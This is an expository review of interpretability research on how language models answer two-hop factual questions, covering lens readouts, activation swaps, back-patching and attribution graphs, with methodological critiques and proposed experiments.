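A swap shows that changing the intermediate answer can change the output, and removing the answer tests whether the model needs it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words among the model's ten most likely outputs. Over the widest range, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. With these directions removed, the model did much better on grade-school maths problems if it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally. The intervention is imprecise because it removes ten concepts at once, not just the intermediate answer, but its results are consistent with those of the swaps.

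### Readable but idle, and used but unreadable

In the same study, the researchers found a clear case of a readable word that has no effect. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and asked it to do different tasks with them. Then they replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
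| name the language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| give the currency used before the euro | peseta | franc |
| continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| say whether the passage switches language | yes | yes |

Over eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens readouts about equally often whether or not the task depended on it. The model used the word for the author question but not for the continuation. To continue in Spanish, it could rely on the Spanish text itself, which the swap didn't change. Similarly, a model could recall "France" whenever it reads about the Eiffel Tower but use it for only some questions. A high intermediate score therefore needs to be checked with an intervention on the same task, because evidence from another task may not carry over.

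A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one example, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke the line. The model must have information about the line's length in both cases, but the lens shows it only when the task requires a number. A low score for the intermediate answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model took a direct route. Tracking a line's width is quite different from recalling a director, however, so how often this happens with facts is an open question.

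### A replication with a different result

Anthropic's researchers wrote the study, which examines the company's own models, and Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review it. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he describes trying to replicate the study on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They made a Jacobian lens from 25 text sequences and had to write new test questions that this weaker model could answer. Several results replicated, including those on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not.

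For two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate answer at first seemed to work, though weakly. But when Nanda's group also swapped the final answers as a baseline, that always raised the probability of the new correct answer more than the intermediate swap did.

An answer swap should win in the last layers on any account, because by then the model has finished its lookups and only has to output a word. The intermediate swap should win in the layers before the answer forms, if the model really uses the intermediate answer. When it never wins, a simpler explanation becomes plausible. Nanda thinks that the questions weren't hard enough and included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are linearly related. Suppose that a single vector $c$ leads from any country to its capital:

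$$\text{Paris} = \text{France} + c, \qquad \text{Beijing} = \text{China} + c$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\text{Beijing} - \text{Paris} = \text{China} - \text{France}$$

Replacing France with China then shifts the activation exactly as replacing Paris with Beijing does. The intermediate swap would produce "Beijing" even if the model had never used France to find Paris. In a real model the relation would hold only approximately, so the intermediate swap would work less well than the answer swap, as it did in Qwen.

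Nanda doesn't think this explains the results from Claude. If it did, the two kinds of swap should be about equally effective at the same layers, but the intermediate swap was significantly more effective in the layers where the lens shows intermediate answers. This is a good argument in Claude's case. His explanation of the Qwen result is plausible, but it came after the result, and the replication doesn't test it with harder questions. The test therefore hasn't yet shown that Qwen uses its intermediate answers, and there is even less reason to assume that the figures for Claude apply to a model with 3 billion parameters.

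Better questions would use relations in which no constant shift turns the intermediate answer into the final one. The relation from a company to its chief executive is a good candidate, because linear formulas almost never reproduced it in Hernandez and colleagues' tests. If swapping Nintendo for Toyota made the model name Toyota's chief executive, a linear relation would be unlikely to explain the result.

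### How to test the missing directors

For films, the researcher needs a direction for the whole name, because swapping "Martin" for another first name could fail even if the model uses Scorsese. Gurnee and colleagues found this with composers. The model normally gives "Russian" as the nationality of the man who wrote *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change this answer, but a swap with the template lens, which can give a whole name a single direction, changed it to "German". In a larger test with 112 pairs, swaps with the Jacobian lens worked much less often for names of several tokens, while the template lens did about equally well for short and long names.

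The same method could test the film task. A researcher would make directions for Martin Scorsese and for a director born in another decade, such as Sofia Coppola, born in 1971. If swapping them in the *Cape Fear* question changed the first token of the answer from "194" to "197", the model would have to be using the director. If the year stayed the same, the researcher would have to check that the swap works, by applying it while asking the model who directed *Cape Fear*. If the model then named Coppola but still gave 1942 as the birth year, that would be much better evidence for the direct route than a low intermediate score.

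## In what order the answers form, and whether both routes run together

If a model uses Martin Scorsese to find the year 1942, its representation of Scorsese has to form at a lower layer than the year. If that representation forms at layer 8, at the end of the film's title, it can influence the year at the last position only from layer 9 on. Any signs of the year at the last position in layer 5 must then have another source.

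A decoder shows when an answer becomes readable, which may be later than when it forms, so seeing the final answer before the intermediate one doesn't prove that the model used a direct route. The order is still useful evidence, but the intermediate score omits it by keeping only the intermediate answer's best rank at any layer.

### First hop low, second hop high

The best-known account of the order comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*. They studied six models with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They first removed questions that a model could answer with a part missing, such as this one if the model also output "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is".

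A patchscope decoded the activations, using a prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. When a saved vector replaces the one at the placeholder, the model tends to name and describe whatever the saved vector represents. The model can write out "John Lennon" in full, which avoids the first-token problem.

The researchers decoded at the end of the first-hop phrase ("Imagine") and at the last token of the prompt ("is"). The table gives the share of correctly answered questions in which they found each answer, and the average layer at which it first became readable.

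| Model (number of layers) | Intermediate answer at "Imagine" | Intermediate answer at "is" | Final answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
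| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, the intermediate answer became readable at "Imagine" before the final answer did at "is". Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing between the two positions, partly by blocking attention from "is" to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time. They detected it with at least one method in 78 to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that the model identifies Lennon in the lower layers at "Imagine", passes this information to "is", and finds his spouse in the upper layers.

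The last two columns are less tidy. In three of the six models, the final answer became readable at "is" earlier, on average, than the intermediate answer did at the same position. In Llama 3 70B, it came about 4.5 layers earlier. A researcher who decoded only the last position would have seen the order reversed. (The averages cover different sets of questions, because each includes only successful decodings.)

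The decoding rule is also generous. The researchers inserted each vector at every layer and sampled three texts each time, producing about 3,000 texts per position in a 32-layer model. An answer counted as readable at a layer if any text from that layer's vector contained it. Repeating the procedure with another performer's name would show how many of these matches occur by chance.

### What happens when the first hop finishes too late

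If different layers carry out the two lookups, both groups need access to the relevant facts. The title *Hopping Too Late* refers to a possible failure in which Lennon becomes available at "is" only after the layers that could have found his spouse.

The timing of the intermediate answer in failures supports this only weakly. Biran and colleagues examined questions where the model could recall both facts but failed to combine them. At "Imagine", the intermediate answer appeared later in these failures than in successes in four models, but slightly earlier in the other two. The largest delay was three layers, in Llama 3 8B.

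They therefore tested the idea with an intervention called back-patching, which gives the model a second chance to use its lower layers:

1. Run the model on a question it gets wrong, and save the vector at one position from a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, and put the saved vector in place of the one at an earlier layer, such as layer 8, at the same position.
3. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.
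4. Repeat this for every pair of a later and an earlier layer, and count the question as repaired if any pair gives the right answer.

In this example, layers 9 to 20 process the information twice. The saved vector comes from the same question, so the researcher doesn't supply the intermediate answer or the final one. Back-patching at "Imagine" repaired 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model, and back-patching at "is" repaired 36 to 62%.

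In these rates, a question counts as repaired if any one of many attempts succeeds. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, and the pairs were independent, about 39% of questions would count as repaired. This is only an illustration, because real pairs aren't independent and nobody has measured the chance for a single pair. A fairer test would count how often the same search produces a specific wrong answer of the same type, such as another musician's spouse.

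Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but under the same rule, one harmless pair per question was enough. They say back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and one would have to know which to choose.

In LLaMA 2 13B, repairs at "is" were most common when back-patching moved the vector from an upper layer to a lower one, as one would expect if the second lookup had run out of layers. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching at "is" also repaired slightly more questions than back-patching at "Imagine". One might expect the opposite if the only problem were that Lennon formed too late at "Imagine". The second lookup itself seems to be a common point of failure, which fits the earlier evidence that the second hop is harder.

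### Other ways to fail

A late intermediate answer is only one possible fault. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted the errors that LLaMA 2 7B made on a set of 200 two-hop questions whose separate hops it could answer:

| Error | Example | Wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops after the first hop | head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship | France | 36% |
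| loses the intermediate answer | nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | United Kingdom or Italy | 15% |
| gives something related to the intermediate answer | capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Los Angeles or New York | 14% |
| takes a shortcut from the subject | home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia | Italy | 12% |

They used the logit lens at the last position to examine one example of each. In the "Work from Home" example, the United States emerged only at the last layer, too late to help find Washington. For "I Feel Love", the intermediate answer, Donna Summer, never emerged. In the Chinaglia example, football emerged only weakly, and the model seems to have answered from the footballer's links with Italy.

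Li and colleagues repaired such errors by editing an attention sublayer around layer 18. They ran the model on the failed question, and separately on its second hop with the intermediate answer written out. They then changed the sublayer's output matrix so that the failed question produced the same output there as the one-hop question. After the edit, the right answer was more probable than the model's earlier wrong one on 87.5% of questions, up from 59.5%, and on 52.9% of paraphrases, up from 35.7%. The measure is loose, since the right answer was already more probable on over half of the failed questions before the edit.

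Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied a harder word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". When the model processes "mother", the word "spouse" hasn't appeared yet. On 568 such questions about people, LLaMA 2 7B gave the right answer (here Leopold) 52.3% of the time and the intermediate answer (Maria) 42.4% of the time. In the remaining 5.3%, it applied the second relation directly to the subject and named the subject's spouse, which here would be Constanze.

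Yu and colleagues traced which positions and layers contributed to these outputs. When the model wrongly answered "Maria", it relied more on the upper layers at "mother", where Maria was already a strong candidate, and it extracted this information at about layer 28 of 32. The last few layers raised the score of "Leopold", but the extraction had raised "Maria" even more. This only partly fits the idea of hopping too late, because the second lookup still starts but its result scores lower than the intermediate answer. It also gives one reason a wrong answer can come with a high intermediate score.

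Their repair, back attention, is a small trained addition that lets a lower layer read vectors from higher layers. The model then runs its layers again. Adding it to layer 6 raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, with similar gains in three other models. Back-patching needs no training, but the researchers fine-tuned back attention on the tasks, so some of the improvement may come from practice with this type of question. In the Mozart example, though, back attention moved information from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last position, which would help if the intermediate answer had formed too late.

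### Several intermediate answers at once

*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) reports that the middle layers hold many candidate intermediate answers with different strengths, rather than the single answer described so far, which either forms or doesn't. In this account, the second hop operates on all the candidates together. For example, when asked for the capital of the country where someone was born, a model could give France a high score and Belgium a lower one, then raise the scores of Paris and Brussels in the same proportion.

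They tested this on 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the capital or the calling code of the country. For each question, they used the logit lens at a middle layer to get scores for 117 countries, which form a vector $a_1$. They then fitted a matrix $Q$ to predict the final layer's scores for all possible answers, $a_2$:

$$a_2 \approx Q\,a_1$$

The matrix depends on the second hop, such as country to capital, but not on the person. In a simplified example with three countries, $a_1$ might be (3, 2, 0) for France, Belgium and Japan. If $Q$ passes each country's score to its capital, $a_2$ is (3, 2, 0) for Paris, Brussels and Tokyo.

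From about two thirds of the way through the layers, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on questions not used to fit the matrix (average $R^2$ above 0.5). For the first digit of the calling code, $R^2$ reached 0.86 in LLaMA 2 13B. The order of the highest-scoring countries also tended to match the order of their answers.

The pattern continued for invented people, about whom the model couldn't have learned any facts. The researchers made up 100 names and used matrices fitted on real celebrities to predict the answer scores. The average $R^2$ fell but stayed above 0.3, and for calling codes it was 0.61. The model presumably guessed a few countries from the sound of each name and then used the guesses much as it uses facts it has learned. An intermediate answer in a readout therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned the first fact.

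Shalev and colleagues point out that they haven't shown causation. The 117 country scores could also work as a general summary of the residual stream, and a regression can recover the answer from such a summary even if the model never uses the countries. They compared the country scores with the middle-layer scores of the answers themselves, which predicted the final scores less well on average. For calling codes, though, the comparison is uneven because it sets 117 country scores against the scores of nine digits, and more predictors can capture more of the state. The scores of 117 unrelated words would be a better control because the number of predictors would be equal.

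In Shalev and colleagues' account, the model works in parallel only in that it processes several candidates at once. The countries still rise before the answers and fall as the answers replace them, so each candidate follows the compositional route. A country ranked fifth by the intermediate score could therefore still contribute to the output. However, the method is of little use for films and birth years because it doesn't work for categories without clear tokens of their own, and the paper gives years as an example.

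### When the final answer appears first

*Layer-Order Inversion* challenges the order itself. The study used the same type of patchscope as Biran and colleagues on questions with two, three and four hops that the models answered correctly. It compared the first intermediate answer at the subject's last token with the final answer at the last token of the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

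| Number of hops | First intermediate answer readable | Final answer readable | Questions where the final answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 | 70% |

On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable, on average, before the first intermediate one. A strict sequence of lookups probably couldn't produce this. If layer 4 at the last token already contains the final answer, that early signal can't depend on an intermediate answer that forms at layer 5 or 6.

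The study reports no inversion for two-hop questions, which is true of the averages but not of every question. In its own count of the 258 two-hop questions where both answers were readable, the intermediate answer came first in 57%, the final answer came first in 37%, and the two tied in 5%. If the order were random, each answer would come first about equally often, so the two-hop data favour the sequential order, but with many exceptions.

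Some of the exceptions are probably noise. The study notes that vectors from the lowest layers can make the model generate common names, such as those of countries and cities, which sometimes match an answer by chance. When the researchers kept only the 10% of texts most similar to the question, the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. The other model, GPT-J, showed no inversion on average between the first intermediate answer and the final one at any chain length. The evidence for inversion on long chains therefore comes mainly from Llama 3.

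The study explains the early answers with a model it calls probabilistic recall and extraction, which extends an account by Geva and colleagues. In their account, early MLPs recall many attributes of a subject and later attention picks out the relevant one. In the extended model, MLPs at every position recall whatever the preceding words make likely, including facts from later in the chain. At the end of the Eiffel Tower sentence, "Paris" might become active in the lower layers because the context contains both "capital" and "Eiffel Tower", even if "France" has not reached that position. The study compares this early recall to an intuition, which can influence the answer without being part of a chain of lookups.

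For a two-hop question, its formula reduces to

$$P(y \mid x) \approx P(\text{comp})\,P(f(x) \mid x)\,P(y \mid f(x)) + P(\text{direct})\,P(y \mid \text{direct}, x)$$

plus a remainder for all other paths. Here $P(\text{comp})$ and $P(\text{direct})$ are the weights of the two routes. Suppose the compositional route has a weight of 0.7, with a 90% chance of finding the intermediate answer and an 80% chance of then finding the final one. If the direct route has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds 40% of the time, the right answer has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 62%.

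The study doesn't estimate these weights, and it's unclear what they would correspond to inside a model. A forward pass involves no random choice between routes, since the same prompt produces the same activations every time. Randomness enters only when the model samples a word from the output probabilities. The formula is best read as describing several influences that act together.

To test whether the early recall matters, the researchers ran each question normally and again with random noise added to the subject's embedding. They then inserted single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell:

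$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patched}}$$

In GPT-J, lower-layer activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens had much less effect than the subject. The study shows these results in a heat map without numerical values, so their size is uncertain. They also fit poorly with the decoding results, because final answers on long chains appeared earliest in Llama 3, where lower-layer activations at the last tokens mattered less. An effect at the last tokens shows that some information about the subject matters there, but that information may not be the final answer.

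The study also proposes that back-patching, which moves a later vector to an earlier layer, works by strengthening the early recall of the final answer rather than by giving the second lookup more layers. Both explanations predict that back-patching will correct some wrong answers. A researcher could test between them by back-patching and then removing the intermediate answer. The correction should fail if it depends on a second lookup, but mostly persist if back-patching only strengthens a direct association.

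For two-hop questions, the extended model explains the exceptions to the sequential order better than a strict sequence does. But it can fit almost any order, because it allows any fact to become available at any position. Until someone measures the weights of the paths, its fit to existing data is only modest support for it.

### Two routes in the same forward pass

A model can use both routes on the same question. The clearest example is the Dallas question, where Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace both a path through Texas and a direct shortcut to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To build such a graph, researchers approximate parts of the model with units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The graph shows two paths to the same word as separate chains,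 which a decoder can't do.

Such graphs can contain hundreds of features, and people usually group them by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini group the features in graphs of Gemma 2 2B. They wrote 100 questions that ask for a capital, 50 with a US state as the intermediate answer and 50 with a country. They kept roughly the 40 to 80 most influential features in each graph. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate answer in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the researchers found relevant features that it had missed.

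GPT-5 mini was given the question and Gemma's three most likely next words, so it could have guessed to look for "Texas". But the researchers also found that switching off the intermediate group lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling its strength raised it, whether or not Gemma had originally answered the question correctly. The groups therefore seem to represent something Gemma uses.

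This is good evidence that the compositional route contributes to the answers to nearly all of these questions, but it doesn't rule out a direct route running alongside it. If switching off "Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 90% to 50%, the experiment would count as a success, although something else would still support the answer. Limiting the graph to the most influential features could also hide weak direct links. The questions name both steps, which may favour the compositional route.

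The graphs also show candidates competing in parallel, much as Shalev and colleagues describe. For the sentence "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", Gemma 2 2B had separate active groups for animation, documentary and other film categories, and its likely next words named the corresponding awards. The researchers picked this graph as one of two interesting examples from a set of 1,000, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

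### What the overlap means for sorting questions

The intermediate score encourages researchers to label each question compositional or direct. If both routes can run together, these labels describe what the lens shows but don't measure how much each route contributes. The Dallas question would presumably count as compositional because "Texas" is readable, even if the shortcut provided most of the support for "Austin". Conversely, "Texas" might rank 30th and still contribute. The two humps in Khandelwal and Pavlick's scores don't settle whether each question uses only one route, since a readout can change sharply between questions while the routes' contributions change gradually.

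Their patching experiment comes closer, because the effects were larger in the high-scoring group than in the low-scoring one. But a difference between group averages is compatible with either a mixture, in which both routes contribute to every answer in proportions that may vary, or a choice, in which one route produces each answer and the other contributes almost nothing.

Averages can't show whether the model mixes both routes on every question or chooses one route for each question. Suppose, as an invented example, that the right answer normally leads its strongest rival by 4 logits. If the model mixes the routes, each provides 2 logits of that lead on every question. If it chooses one route for each question, and uses each route on half of the questions, the chosen route provides all 4. In both cases, each route provides an average of 2 logits.

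| Intervention | Mixture, every question | Choice, compositional questions | Choice, direct questions | Choice, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| remove the intermediate answer | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| block the direct link | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the model chooses one route for each question or mixes both, the average lead after every intervention is the same, and only the results for individual questions differ. A researcher should therefore plot the effect of removing the intermediate answer for each question. Two clusters, one near no effect and one near the full lead, would suggest a choice, while effects in between would suggest a mixture. The effect should be measured as a difference in logits, because a softmax can make a gradual change in the lead look like a sudden switch in probability.

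If the model still gives the same final answer after the intermediate answer is removed, blocking the direct link as well would help to show whether the direct route produced it. An attribution graph can suggest where that link is. If the final answer stays the same after both interventions, the researcher has overlooked a path. Later layers may also compensate for whatever an intervention removes, which would make each route look less important than it is in an ordinary run.

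Researchers could test for both routes without removing anything by making the routes disagree. They could swap the intermediate answer "Texas" for "California" but leave "Dallas" unchanged. If the swap works fully, the model should answer "Sacramento" when it uses only the compositional route and "Austin" when it uses only the direct route. If it uses both, both capitals should have high scores. Existing swap experiments mostly count how often the new answer ranks first, so they would miss this result unless the researchers also recorded how far the old answer fell.

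If the direct link comes from texts that mention Dallas and Austin together, it should be weaker for a small Texan town that rarely appears alongside the state capital. In a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2, a researcher could count these joint mentions for different towns and compare them with the effect of removing "Texas". If the model mixes the two routes, the effect should grow gradually as joint mentions become rarer. If it uses only one route at a time, the effect for individual towns should jump from almost nothing to almost the whole lead, although the average could still change smoothly if the jump came at a different point for each town.
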